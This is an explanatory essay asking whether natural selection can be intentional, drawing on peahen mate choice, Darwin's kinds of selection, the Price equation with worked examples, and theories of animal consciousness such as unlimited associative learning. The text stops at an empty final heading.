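# Can natural selection be intentional? Organisms that choose, the intentional stance, and the objection to purpose in evolution

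## What the question asks

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more or fewer descendants. Biologists usually say that it has no aims. Yet very often another animal decides whether an organism leaves descendants, by comparing the available options and choosing one. Whether this kind of selection is intentional depends on what "intentional" means and which part of the process the question is about.

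Take a peahen in the breeding season. Several peacocks stand in view with their trains raised and rattling. She mates with one of them and leaves. If many peahens make similar choices, and if sons take after their fathers, then after enough generations peacocks will look different. Aims could enter this story at three places. The peahen herself may want something. The slow change in peacocks over the generations may be heading somewhere. And the peacocks that come out of it court hens and avoid leopards, while their trains seem to be *for* something. So one can ask whether the selector has aims, whether the process has aims, and whether the products have aims. (A selector is whatever makes some variants leave more descendants than others: a cold winter, a predator, a mate or a breeder.)

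An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Cold winters have no desires, but they have helped to produce animals with many. A plant breeder with a definite aim can produce a cabbage, which has no aims. A peahen that wants a particular male presumably has no view about what peacocks should look like in a thousand generations, so the process would have no aim even if the selector clearly had intentions.

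Biologists still do not know which traits peahens use to choose a mate. Singh and Jagadeeshan (2025), in *A long tail of truth and beauty*, list several studies that found a link between features of the train and mating success. They also cite a seven-year study by Takahashi and colleagues, which found that neither train length nor the number of eyespots affected how many copulations a male achieved. *Biomechanics of the Peacock’s Display* (2016) takes it as known that eyespots influence peahens, and Singh and Jagadeeshan propose that peahens respond to size, vigour and beauty together. *Explaining sex*, a 2025 critique of the theory of sexual selection, therefore overstates the case when it concludes from the Takahashi study that peacock researchers have given up the idea that the train serves to attract females. The three questions arise whichever of these papers is right.

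### The three conditions

For natural selection to occur, the members of a population must differ in their traits, their offspring must tend to inherit those traits, and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves.

Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, uses the example of green and brown beetles in a brown habitat, where birds find the green ones more easily. Some invented numbers show how the process runs. Suppose that half the beetles are brown, that each colour breeds true, and that brown beetles leave three surviving offspring for every two that green beetles leave. If p is the share of brown beetles in one generation, their share in the next is

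p′ = 3p / (3p + 2(1 − p)).

The share of brown beetles rises from 50% to 60%, then to 69% and 77%, and passes 98% after ten generations. The formula has no term for what kills the beetles. If a frost killed green beetles at the same rate as the birds do, the population would change in exactly the same way. So the theory alone doesn't show whether a selector has aims, and biologists can use it without ever considering the question.

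The conditions rule out some cases. Singh and Jagadeeshan examined museum specimens of peacocks and found that the train feathers grow in alternating rows of ten and eleven, with new rows appearing as the bird ages. Only a handful of the specimens had the feather base intact, but if the pattern holds generally, adult peacocks of the same age hardly differ in their number of eyespots. In that case, peahens could not be selecting for an inherited difference in that number, even if they liked eyespots.

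### Darwin's kinds of selection

Charles Darwin had to defend the word "selection" against readers who took it to imply a chooser. He later divided selection into three kinds in *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 work on variation under domestication. In methodical selection, a breeder "systematically endeavours to modify a breed according to some predetermined standard". In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy the rest, with no thought of altering the breed. Natural selection happens through the struggle for existence. The first two kinds make up artificial selection, and Darwin thought they shade into each other.

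"Unconscious" is a slightly unfortunate word. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin describes a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, with no wish to change the breed. He chooses his dogs consciously, so his selection is intentional as regards the dogs, though not as regards the breed. If peahens have wants at all, they are much more like him than like the methodical breeder.

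Sexual selection is Darwin's name for selection through competition over mates, in which the loser need not die but leaves few or no offspring. Shuker and Kvarnemo (2021), in *The definition of sexual selection*, define it as any selection that arises from differences in fitness associated with nonrandom success in competing for access to gametes (eggs and sperm) for fertilization. This covers both fighting between males and mate choice. Their definition of mate choice is deliberately broad. Choice occurs whenever some trait of the choosing sex biases mating or fertilization, and the trait may be anatomical or physiological, so a reproductive tract that favours some sperm over others would qualify. A biologist who reports "mate choice" in peafowl is therefore not yet claiming that the peahen has a preference in the psychological sense. Darwin did credit female animals with an aesthetic taste,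 and Shuker and Kvarnemo suspect that this is partly why his contemporaries accepted male combat much more readily than female choice.

Whether sexual selection counts as natural selection is a matter of convention. Shuker and Kvarnemo follow the biologist John Endler, who distinguishes a broad sense of natural selection, which covers every component of fitness, from a narrow sense, which covers components such as survival and fecundity but excludes competition for mates. Using the narrow sense would make the peahen irrelevant to whether natural selection is intentional, but it would still include predation, and predators also choose their victims.

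### Intentional and intensional

In philosophy, "intentionality" means the property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. A peahen's perception of a particular male has intentionality if it is about that male. An intention is a state of mind with a special role in bringing about action, such as a breeder's plan to pair two pigeons tomorrow. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intentionality*). In everyday English, "intentional" just means "on purpose". So selection could involve intentionality, through a chooser whose perceptions and desires are about possible mates, even if nobody intended any evolutionary result.

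"Intensional", with an *s*, describes a sentence context in which replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Most sentences allow the replacement. If the oldest peacock is also the loudest, then whoever fed the oldest peacock fed the loudest. But if the heir poisoned the count and she doesn't know it, "She wants to marry the heir" may be true while "She wants to marry the man who poisoned the count" is false.

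"Intentional" and "intensional" sound the same, and they are also connected, since reports of beliefs and desires are typically intensional. In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed intensionality as a test for intentionality. The Stanford entry argues that the test fails in both directions. Seeing seems to be about something, yet a report of seeing stays true when one name for the thing seen replaces another. Anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary also saw Ajar, because Ajar was Gary's other name. Conversely, a compass carries information about the location of the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, even if they live at the Pole. Here, replacing one description of the place with another makes the report false, even though no mind is involved.

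The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of things and selection for properties shows that a statement about selection *for* a property can also become false when one term is replaced by another that applies to the same things. This makes the statement intensional, with an "s". Concluding from this alone that selection is intentional, with a "t", would confuse two different concepts because their names are spelled alike.

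### Ends, functions and goals

Teleology is explanation by an end or purpose, as in "the cat is sitting by the fridge in order to get fed." Dresow and Love (2023) point out in *Teleonomy* that people also use the word for what needs explaining, the apparent purposiveness of living things, and the two uses are worth keeping apart.

A function is what a part is for. Pumping blood is a function of the heart, but making a thumping noise is only something the heart does. Philosophers disagree about what makes this so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), revised in 2026, classifies their accounts. On Larry Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. On later "selected effects" accounts, hearts have the function of pumping because natural selection favoured them for it.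 Robert Cummins held instead that a function is a part's contribution to some capacity of the whole system, whatever the part's history. Only accounts like Wright's treat a function as part of why the trait exists.

A system's behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same end from different starting points and after disturbances. A mammal's body, for example, returns to roughly the same temperature after a cold night or a hot run. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow analysed such behaviour, in both animals and machines, as purpose controlled by feedback. A trait can have a function without being goal-directed. A beetle's brown colour has the function of concealment, but it does not adjust to reach any end.

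Around 1900 several theories of evolution as a striving process were popular, including Henri Bergson's, with its vital impulse. The next generations of biologists rejected these theories and were uncomfortable with all this vocabulary. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh suggested the term "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe them without treating goals as causes. Ernst Mayr adopted the term and tied it to genetic programs. He argued that a bird beginning its migration acts purposefully because it runs such a program, whereas evolution has no program and therefore no purpose. George Williams used "teleonomy" for the study of functions, and Jacques Monod used it for the project of self-reproduction that he saw in all living things. Mayr complained that Monod's concept was indistinguishable from adaptation.

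Dresow and Love attribute the word's decline partly to this overextension. It also declined because philosophers in the 1970s showed that explanation by natural selection is a respectable form of teleological explanation, so biologists no longer needed a euphemism. Mayr's use of the word implied that organisms can be goal-directed but evolution cannot. Dresow and Love doubt that his criterion, the presence of a genetic program, still works. If they are right, the claim that evolution is not goal-directed needs some other support.

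### What the objection to purpose denies

When biologists say that evolution has no purpose, they are usually denying several things at once, and selection by an organism that chooses is relevant to only some of them. The Stanford entry on teleology reports four complaints about teleological notions that Mayr listed in 1988: they seem to require a special life-force, they seem to let future outcomes cause present traits, they seem for both reasons to clash with mechanistic explanation, and they attribute mental action where there is no mind. Other critics add that these notions can't be tested.

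They deny that variation arises because organisms need it. Green beetles do not turn brown because brown would be safer. This claim is compatible with a selector that chooses. Darwin wrote that even the breeder "does not attempt to cause variability". The breeder causes some by accident when he crosses breeds or moves animals to new conditions, but he has to wait for the variation he wants.

They also deny that the future causes the past, which is equally safe. If a pigeon breeder wants a bird with a larger crop, his present idea of it causes what he does today, not the bird that may hatch years later. Explanations by selection don't need backward causation either. Dresow and Love explain present hearts by the pumping of past hearts, which kept their owners alive to breed.

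The claim that natural selection lacks foresight is easier to challenge. Pittendrigh described adaptations as makeshifts accepted "in the hindsight, not the foresight, of natural selection". That is true of selection by frost, but a methodical breeder looks many generations ahead, and the pointer-keeper looks at least as far as the next litter. How far a peahen looks ahead, if at all, is an empirical question, and she may well look no further than the mating itself.

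Finally, biologists deny that any designer oversees the process. The Stanford entry on intentionality treats natural selection as the standard example of unintentional selection, because no intentional agent is responsible for the sorting. That goes too far as a claim about every case. When a peahen mates with one male and leaves four, she is responsible for that sorting, and whether she counts as an intentional agent is the point in dispute. Mayr's complaint is about attributing mind where there is none, so it doesn't apply to organisms that have minds. Biologists can still deny that there is an overseer, since no peahen, or generation of peahens, supervises how peacocks evolve.

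### Design and past selection

Kampourakis, who writes for biology teachers, thinks they have been correcting the wrong mistake. A pupil who says that eagles have wings in order to fly is not necessarily wrong; it depends on how the pupil explains the connection. The pupil may think that God or Nature made the wings for flying, which Kampourakis calls external design teleology, or that eagles got wings because they needed them, which he calls internal design teleology. Or the pupil may think that wings gave the eagle's ancestors an advantage and that selection therefore maintained them. Kampourakis calls this selection teleology, and it is the only kind he accepts for organisms.

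His argument for it starts with the brown colour found among the beetles, which conceals them and so helps them avoid predators. Selection therefore favours brown, which makes concealment a cause of the colour's presence. Since the effect helped to bring about the trait, one can properly say that the trait exists in order to have that effect.

Kampourakis argues against the need-based story by comparing dolphins and sharks. Both live under water, so both should have gills if animals had whatever features they needed to survive there. Dolphins have lungs because their ancestors lived on land. Kampourakis also describes orcas separating a newborn grey whale from its mother and pushing it under until it drowned. The calf needed gills and did not have them, which counts against the reply a defender of needs might make, that lungs supply a dolphin with oxygen well enough.

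Kampourakis reserves external design for artefacts, whose functions come from their makers' intentions, and says that for organisms there is no agent to whom one could ascribe such an intention. This is right about eagles but harder to say of the pouter pigeon, a fancy breed with an enormous inflatable crop. The crop exists because birds with bigger crops left more offspring, so past selection explains it. But those birds left more offspring because pigeon-fanciers wanted big crops, which is the intention of an outside agent. The peacock's train poses a milder version of the same problem if peahens did shape it, since past selection again explains the trait, and the peahens that did the selecting could see well and possibly had tastes.

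## The case that selection has no aims

In ordinary English, selecting is something people do on purpose, so biologists who deny that selection has aims have always had to explain that they do not mean the word in that sense. The dispute began over whether Darwin should have chosen the word "selection."

### Darwin's chooser

In the *Origin*, Darwin wrote of natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation in the world, rejecting the bad and preserving the good. His drafts went further. The historian Robert Young, in *Darwin's Metaphor and the Philosophy of Science*, quotes an 1842 sketch in which Darwin imagined a being "infinitely more sagacious than man" who selects variations over thousands of years with certain ends in view. If hares were becoming more common, this being might foresee that longer legs and keener sight would help a dog-like animal, and so produce a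 greyhound. In the much longer book Darwin was writing before the *Origin*, Nature is a "she" who examines every nerve and muscle "with a severe eye".

Several readers objected to the term "natural selection", and Darwin answered them in the third edition of the *Origin*, in 1861. Some thought "selection" implied that the animals that become modified choose consciously. One objection was that natural selection could not apply to plants, since plants have no will. Darwin conceded that, taken literally, "natural selection is a false term". But he pointed out that chemists spoke of elective affinities although no acid elects its base, and that nobody objected to saying that gravity rules the planets. By "Nature" he meant only the combined action and product of many natural laws. This answer is surely right about selection by frost or drought, but less obviously right about a peahen choosing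 a mate or a pigeon-fancier choosing which birds to breed, where the selection might be literal.

Five years after the 1861 passage, Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, complained to Darwin that intelligent people still misunderstood it (*From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*). An anonymous reviewer had just charged Darwin with failing to see that natural selection needs an intelligent "chooser" to keep constant watch, as a breeder does. The French philosopher Paul Janet apparently believed that it needed thought and direction. Wallace blamed the term itself, Darwin's constant comparison with breeders and his habit of personifying Nature. He urged Darwin to adopt Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", because nobody could suppose that survival requires a chooser. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest*, Wallace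 crossed out "natural selection" in his own copy of the *Origin* and pencilled Spencer's phrase in the margin.

In his reply, *To A. R. Wallace 5 July 1866*, Darwin said he liked Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" and wished Wallace's letter had come two months earlier, because the printers had almost finished a new edition. His main objection was that the phrase would not serve as the subject of a verb. One can write that natural selection preserves a variation, but hardly that survival of the fittest preserves it. The objection is fair, though the construction Darwin wanted to keep is the one that makes selection sound like an agent. Young wrongly says that Darwin then ignored Wallace's advice. In the fifth edition, of 1869, Darwin added the phrase to the heading of the fourth chapter and inserted it at thirteen places in the text. The misreadings continued, and by 1871 James Martineau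 had taken the new phrase to mean survival of the *better*.

Wallace also noticed that Darwin used "natural selection" in two senses, for the preservation of some variations and rejection of others, and for the resulting change in a species. Darwin called the criticism unanswerable but thought the slip had done no harm, since nobody else had spotted it. The distinction does matter to the question of intention, because a peahen could intend the sorting without intending the change. Natural selection could therefore be intentional in the first sense but not in the second.

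Wallace also remarked that Nature exterminates the worst variations more than it selects the best. This describes a hard winter well but not mate choice, because the males a peahen rejects go on living. The phrase "survival of the fittest" removes the imaginary chooser, partly by directing attention to cases with no real chooser.

### How much work the metaphor did

Young first took up this question in a 1971 essay whose title asked whether nature selects. In the later essay he argues that the language of choice was more than decoration. Darwin said that studying domestic breeding had given him his theory, and he devoted the first two hundred pages of his long unpublished book to breeding. Young draws on L. T. Evans, who found that Darwin began to write "selection" instead of "picking" after reading a treatise on cattle in 1840. Modern scientists claim to have given up explanation by purposes,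 yet Young says that one of their central theories grew out of a comparison with people who have purposes. Darwin's appeal to gravity makes Young wonder about gravity too, instead of reassuring him.

Breeders helped Darwin find and explain his theory, but Wallace reached much the same theory without using them, which is good evidence that it doesn't need a chooser. In the 1858 paper that announced the theory, Wallace denied that we could learn anything from domestic animals about how permanent varieties are in the wild. Yet when Darwin first read Wallace's version, he said that Wallace could not have made a better short abstract of Darwin's own 1842 sketch, which included the sagacious being.

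There is also little sign that the metaphor misled Darwin. Labrador-Montero (2025), in *Darwin and His Reflection on the Use of Metaphors in Science*, argues that Darwin used his metaphors deliberately and thought critically about their limits, and the 1861 passage fits that reading. A reader might still suspect that the modern theory includes a chooser under a more technical name, and the best place to check is the mathematics.

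### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. The simplest version applies to a trait that offspring inherit exactly. Let z be the trait, such as tail length, and let w be an individual's fitness, meaning here the number of offspring it leaves. With a bar for the average and Δ for the change, the equation is

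Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures how much the two vary together. It is the average, over all individuals, of each one's deviation from mean fitness multiplied by its deviation from the mean trait value.

An individual with trait z contributes w offspring that also have trait z, so the average trait among the offspring is the average of wz divided by the average fitness, w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, leaves the average of wz minus w̄z̄, all divided by w̄. The numerator is the covariance of w and z. Dividing by w̄ removes the effect of population growth. If every individual had twice as many offspring, the covariance and w̄ would both double, and the change in the average trait would stay the same.

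Suppose four males have tails of 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm and leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 sons, respectively. The average tail length is 25 cm and the average number of sons is 1. For simplicity, each son's tail is exactly as long as his father's.

| Tail (cm) | Sons | Tail minus 25 | Sons minus 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −15 | −1 | 15 |
| 20 | 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

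The products average 7.5, so the equation gives a rise in average tail length of 7.5 cm, from 25 to 32.5 cm. The sons' tails are 20, 30, 40 and 40 cm, which also average 32.5 cm.

*The Price equation program* (2018) shows that the covariance gives the total change only if trait values pass on unchanged. Real sons differ from their fathers, so Price's full equation adds a second term, the average difference between sons and fathers, with each father weighted by his number of sons. If poor food left every son 2 cm shorter than he would otherwise have been, the average would rise by 5.5 cm instead of 7.5. Biologists attribute the covariance part to selection.

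We can also replace tail length with fitness itself. The right-hand side then becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average, which can't be negative. If there is no mutation and each genotype's fitness stays fixed, average fitness therefore rises until only the fittest of the original genotypes remain, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows. This is the closest the mathematics comes to giving selection an aim, and actual selection often doesn't maximize fitness.

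### A fox, a peahen and a breeder

The male with the longest tail could have had two sons for at least three reasons. Perhaps a fox seizes these birds from behind, and a long tail comes off in its mouth while the bird escapes. The 10 cm male dies before he can breed, the next two survive for one season, and the 40 cm male survives for two. Or there may be no fox, and the peahens choose among the males. None mates with the 10 cm male, one mates with each of the middle two, and two mate with the last. Or a breeder who wants long tails for a show may arrange those same matings. If each season survived or each mating produces one son, the numbers are the same in all three cases, and the average tail length rises to 32.5 cm.

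In its strongest form, the modern argument is that the number of sons each parent left, and what those sons were like, explain the whole change in tails without any mention of a mind. Replacing one selector with another doesn't change the calculation, just as it didn't matter whether birds or frost killed the beetles. So the argument establishes at least that having an aim cannot be part of what makes something selection.

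The philosopher John Wilkins goes further in the comments under *Does teleology hang on in Venice?* (2010), a post on his blog Evolving Thoughts. He holds that selection is unintentional even when it acts on creatures with intentions. Lions intend to eat gazelles and gazelles intend to escape, but intending something doesn't make it happen, and what does happen is the outcome of selection. A commenter, Tam Hunt, replies that in sexual selection the choosing is the selecting, and that even a small choice is a choice.

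The point about lions is weak, because doctors often fail to cure their patients and still treat them intentionally. Wilkins has a stronger argument when he accuses Hunt of a fallacy of composition, which means inferring that a whole has some feature because its parts have it. Traders on Wall Street each meant to make a profit, and together they produced a bubble in bad mortgages that none of them intended. Peahens could likewise choose mates intentionally without intending the effect on how peacocks evolve. This answers Hunt's further claim that nature is purposive at every level, but it doesn't refute his claim that the peahen chooses her mate on purpose, which may well be true.

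### Screening off agency

Biologists use "selective environment" to mean whatever features of the surroundings make some individuals leave more offspring than others. For a population of dark and light moths, the colour of the tree bark might be one such feature. In *The Generalized Selective Environment*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that outside such simple cases, the term does not refer to any single kind of thing.

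Desmond's main example is honour cultures, whose norms endorse violence in answer to an insult. They seem to be more common among herders, whose animals are easy to steal and who often live too far apart to rely on a court or a council. On one theory, the norms spread from mind to mind like a catchy tune, so human minds are the selective environment. On another, the norms come from mental habits that evolved among ancestral hunter-gatherers, so the selective environment is the one those ancestors lived in. A third theory appeals to present ecological conditions, and a fourth adds the community's other norms, which each new norm has to fit. Desmond proposes that these environments, which otherwise have little in common, share a role in explanation: people invoke them to explain adaptation in a way that screens off agency.

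One factor screens off another if, once the first is known, the second adds nothing to the explanation. A herder might work out that a reputation for violence will deter thieves, and act accordingly. If the risk of theft and a history of selection fully explain the norm of violence, then his reasoning adds nothing to the explanation, even if he did reason this way.

Desmond applies this to God, to organisms and to people. Screening off God was Darwin's most important success. It had been unclear how anything except a divine designer could account for the complex adaptations of wild species, and Darwin's theory made the designer unnecessary. Desmond expects that people will never be completely screened off. To support his proposal, he points out that Darwinian explanation has spread through psychology and the humanities but hardly at all through physics and chemistry, where there was no agency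 to displace. This is suggestive, although it may also matter that few of the things physicists study reproduce and pass on their traits.

Desmond leaves the question open for organisms. When a plant's stem lengthens in response to its surroundings, a mechanism shaped by past selection may be enough to explain the response. He is less sure that such a mechanism is enough when organisms respond well to surroundings too irregular for selection to have prepared them. He also notes that Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, seems to explain the peacock's tail by saying that peahens find it beautiful.

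The peacock example involves two possible agents, and the screening works much better on the peacock than on the peahen. No peacock grew a train by trying to, so an explanation by selection can leave out his efforts. The peahen is part of his selective environment, but that doesn't make her any less of an agent. Desmond says the catchy-tune theory treats the human mind as a passive resource, like something to be mined. A biologist who calculates peacocks' fitness with the peahens' taste held fixed treats peahens in much the same way. That simplification is sensible for many purposes, but because it assumes the taste is fixed, it cannot show that the taste is unimportant.

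### If preferences changed

The Price equation has no term for minds, teeth or cold. If the lack of a term showed that the peahens' preferences explain nothing, it would also show that the fox's teeth explain nothing. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) states explicitly that the covariance does not imply causation. The trait could cause high fitness, high fitness could cause the trait, or something else could cause both. For instance, an inherited resistance to parasites might give a male both a longer tail and a longer life. Tails would then lengthen even if no fox, peahen or breeder noticed them.

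To explain why fitness differed, we have to ask what would have changed the differences. In the second generation, the males have tails of 20, 30, 40 and 40 cm. If the peahens came to prefer short tails, the 20 cm male might have two sons, the 30 cm male and one of the 40 cm males one each, and the other 40 cm male none. The average would then fall from 32.5 to 27.5 cm. The same change in preference would make no difference in the breeder's yard, where the hens don't choose their mates, but a new fashion at the show could reverse the result. In the fox's case, a change in how the fox hunts would alter the result. The first-generation numbers are the same in all three cases, but a different change would alter the second-generation numbers in each.

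Even if peahens' taste never changes, the result of selection depends on what that taste is. Suppose that peahens compare the males in front of them, so that the one with the longest tail gets two sons and the one with the shortest gets none. They would produce the original 0, 1, 1 and 2 sons. So would peahens with a fixed standard, who ignore any tail under 15 cm and mate twice as often with any male whose tail is over 35 cm. The results differ in the next generation. The peahens who compare raise the average tail length to 37.5 cm (two males tie for longest, and one of them gets the extra son). The peahens with a fixed standard raise it only to 35 cm, because both 40 cm males get two sons and the 20 cm male still gets one.

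This is an example of a known limit of the equation. According to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), its most abstract form does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* likewise notes that the present covariance gives only the immediate change in the trait's average. To predict later changes, a biologist needs to know how the trait is distributed and how fitness will depend on it. When peahens do the selecting, the relation between trait and fitness depends on what they prefer.

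A defender of the standard view could reply that the preferences themselves evolved. If past selection gave peahens a liking for long tails, then perhaps their choices add nothing to an explanation based on that selection. But a preference can have an evolutionary explanation and still be a cause, just as a fox's teeth evolved and still kill birds.

Wilkins has a better reply: sexual selection requires only a disposition to choose. He doubts that female guppies intend their mates to have longer tails; they just respond to a certain stimulus. A clockwork peahen built to approach the longest tail in view would change peacocks just as a living one does, and resetting the clockwork would have the same effect as a change of taste. So the example of changing preferences shows that how peahens choose explains something about peacocks, but not that peahens want anything. They would have to want something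 for this to be mental selection, which is Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg's term for selection guided by animals' conscious perceptions and desires.

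## The case that choosing animals make some selection intentional

Darwin thought that many female animals want something when they choose a mate. Near the end of *The Descent of Man*, his 1871 book on human origins and sexual selection, he drew the "remarkable conclusion" that the brain has indirectly shaped other parts of the body. He argued that weapons, songs, bright colours and ornaments had arisen through love, jealousy, a sense of beauty and choice, and that these powers of mind depend on the brain.

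One of Darwin's arguments was based on the great trouble males take to display. If females could not appreciate the displays, this labour would be "thrown away", which he found impossible to believe. The males' effort shows that the displays must affect the females somehow. But the effort would also be worthwhile if females responded mechanically and felt nothing, so Darwin needed some further reason to think that a peahen enjoys what she sees.

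Darwin also found no sign of mate choice in starfish, segmented worms, or jellyfish and their relatives, which he attributed to their imperfect senses and low mental powers. But he didn't treat the absence of choice as proof that an animal lacks a mind, because he found no sexual selection in octopuses and squid either, and he thought they were highly intelligent. In his 1874 preface, he expected several of his conclusions to turn out wrong, but wrote that his conviction of the power of sexual selection "remains unshaken".

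### Noble and McGinn on intentional selection

The physiologist Denis Noble, in *The Illusions of the Modern Synthesis* (2021), defends Darwin's view against the mainstream evolutionary theory of the past eighty years. Noble regards natural selection as a passive filter, in which individuals survive at different rates but nobody selects them. He thinks real selection happens only when an organism chooses. He calls sexual selection intentional, and therefore thinks Darwin was right to resist Wallace, who wanted to treat it as a form of natural selection.

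Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, credit Noble with a category of "intentional selection" that includes some encounters between predators and prey. His 2021 remarks about predators mostly concern anticipation and deceit. A wolf that can foresee what its prey will do may mislead it, and the prey may learn to recognize the deception. If so, what the animals expect of each other helps determine which of them survive.

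Noble gives two reasons for taking conscious choice seriously, and neither is very strong. He supports his reading of Darwin with the phrase "consciously exert their mental and bodily powers", but in the *Descent* those words describe males that fight or display, not females that choose. He also argues that because brains use a great deal of energy, consciousness must have brought benefits that outweighed this. The energy use is a good reason to think that brains are useful, but the benefits might come from the brain activity that accompanies conscious experience rather than the experience itself. In *Responsibility for the use of Language*, his reply to his critics, Noble acknowledges that one commentator, Winters, disputes that consciousness evolved because it serves a purpose.

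Some writers in this group set a very low bar for having goals. In *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (2017), Noble and his brother Raymond define a goal as the situation an agent's action leads towards, and they allow that bacterial films and slime moulds may be agents. In *Agency and Choice in Evolution* (2021), Delafield-Butt holds that every organism senses, evaluates and chooses, and he won't rule out intentions even in molecules. By these standards a great deal of selection involves choosers with goals, but calling it intentional no longer sets the peahen apart from other organisms. In *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream*, Noble later ties choice to a demanding kind of learning, an idea he takes from Jablonka and Ginsburg.

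In *The Selective Universe*, the philosopher Colin McGinn divides all selection into two kinds. Nomological selection is selection by laws of nature, through things like temperature and gravity, and it produces stars and glaciers as well as species. Intentional selection is conscious choice, in which an agent picks a type of thing they want to bring into existence, such as a variety of dog. McGinn also counts choosing clothes, food, pets and husbands as intentional selection. These examples don't fit his definition well, since a woman who chooses a husband rarely wants to bring a type of man into existence.

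A peahen's choice of mate is a bit like the choice of a husband. She presumably isn't trying to create a particular type of peacock, but she isn't an impersonal force like gravity either. McGinn classes Darwin's natural selection as nomological, blind and unplanned, and doesn't discuss animals that choose. Jablonka and Ginsburg's category of mental selection covers these cases.

### Between nature and the breeder

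Mental selection, as Jablonka and Ginsburg use the term, is possible only when animals are conscious. They complain that biologists assume, for animals other than humans, that it makes no difference to evolution whether the selecting animal is conscious. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, for example, asked four questions about any trait: how it evolved, what use it has now, how it develops and what mechanism produces it. None of these questions is about mental causes as such. On Tinbergen's scheme, a biologist can fully explain an elephant's adaptations without deciding whether elephants are conscious.

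Jablonka and Ginsburg think life has passed through three great changes in the kinds of goals that exist, and they match a kind of selection to each. Natural selection without minds began with life. Mental selection began when some animals became conscious and started acting to satisfy felt needs. Artificial selection began with human reasoning.

Thirst illustrates what they mean by a felt need. A thirsty antelope feels relief many minutes before drinking has restored its salt balance. This early relief is useful at a water hole full of predators, because the antelope can leave as soon as it feels better. Its goal is to end the feeling of thirst, and what ends that feeling usually but not always corrects the salt balance too.

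Mental selection therefore lies between the other two kinds. Unlike a frost, the selecting animal perceives the options and wants some more than others, but it doesn't reason about what to produce the way a breeder can. Jablonka and Ginsburg describe mental selection as a special form of natural selection. If they are right, minds guide some natural selection as well as selective breeding.

### Unlimited associative learning

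Jablonka and Ginsburg decide which animals are conscious using a method borrowed from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who studied the origin of life. Gánti listed capacities that most scientists would accept as together enough for life, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. He then looked for a single feature that could not arise without all of them, and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to form lineages that vary in an open-ended way.

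For consciousness, by which they mean having any subjective experience at all, such as seeing red or feeling hungry, Jablonka and Ginsburg list eight capacities:

- perceiving an object as a whole while telling its parts apart
- giving things different values in different conditions
- attending to some things and ignoring others
- having states that are about the world and the body (intentionality, in the philosophers' sense)
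- holding information together over time
- controlling one's own movements flexibly
- telling oneself apart from the rest of the world
- sharing information widely among the systems for perception, memory, evaluation and action

Their single marker for the whole list is unlimited associative learning. Associative learning is learning that one thing goes with another, as when a dog learns that a bell means food. It is "unlimited" when there are more possible associations than any animal could form in its lifetime.

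Four abilities define unlimited associative learning, and a bee in a strange garden can illustrate them. The bee can learn to tell one new combination of colour, shape and scent from another that shares some of the same features. It can learn that a flower is worth visiting in the morning but not in the afternoon. It can connect a signal with nectar that arrives after the signal has gone (trace conditioning). And it can build new learning on old, so that a landmark near a rewarding flower becomes attractive too (second-order conditioning). Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, count five features because they list the newness of the stimulus separately from its being a combination.

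Real bees have shown these abilities only piecemeal. According to Birch and colleagues, honeybees can learn about new visual combinations and do second-order conditioning with smells. The evidence for trace conditioning is weaker, because it is hard to be sure that a smell has gone before the reward arrives. Even in rats and pigeons, researchers had tested the abilities separately but never all in one task. Jablonka and Ginsburg nevertheless conclude that every vertebrate tested has unlimited associative learning, along with some arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They infer from fossil brains that it first appeared in the Cambrian, around 500 million years ago.

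The argument that such learning marks consciousness considers the abilities one at a time. The bee has to bind information from two senses into one thing to learn about a colour together with a scent. It needs attention to pick out the flower from the leaves. To connect a vanished signal with a later reward, it must keep a representation of the signal. To learn what its own movements achieve, it has to distinguish a flower that moves in the wind from one that seems to move because the bee has turned. In total, the bee needs all eight capacities on the list. Jablonka and Ginsburg add that the brain processes behind these capacities *constitute* minimal consciousness, much as certain linked chemical reactions constitute life.

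According to the theory, an animal that has unlimited associative learning is conscious, but an animal without this marker may be conscious too. Newborn babies, for example, feel hunger before they can show this kind of learning, because they are born with a brain that evolved to learn this way.

The claim also applies only to living organisms. Birch and colleagues consider the objection that an AI system might achieve open-ended associative learning without most of the eight capacities. They reply that people would have built the system, so its learning would depend on creatures that evolved the ability in the original way. This reply preserves the marker as a guide to evolutionary history, but it leaves open the possibility that a sufficiently sophisticated mechanical peahen might, without feeling anything, make all of a real peahen's choices and have the same effect on peacocks.

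### What a bee does to an orchid

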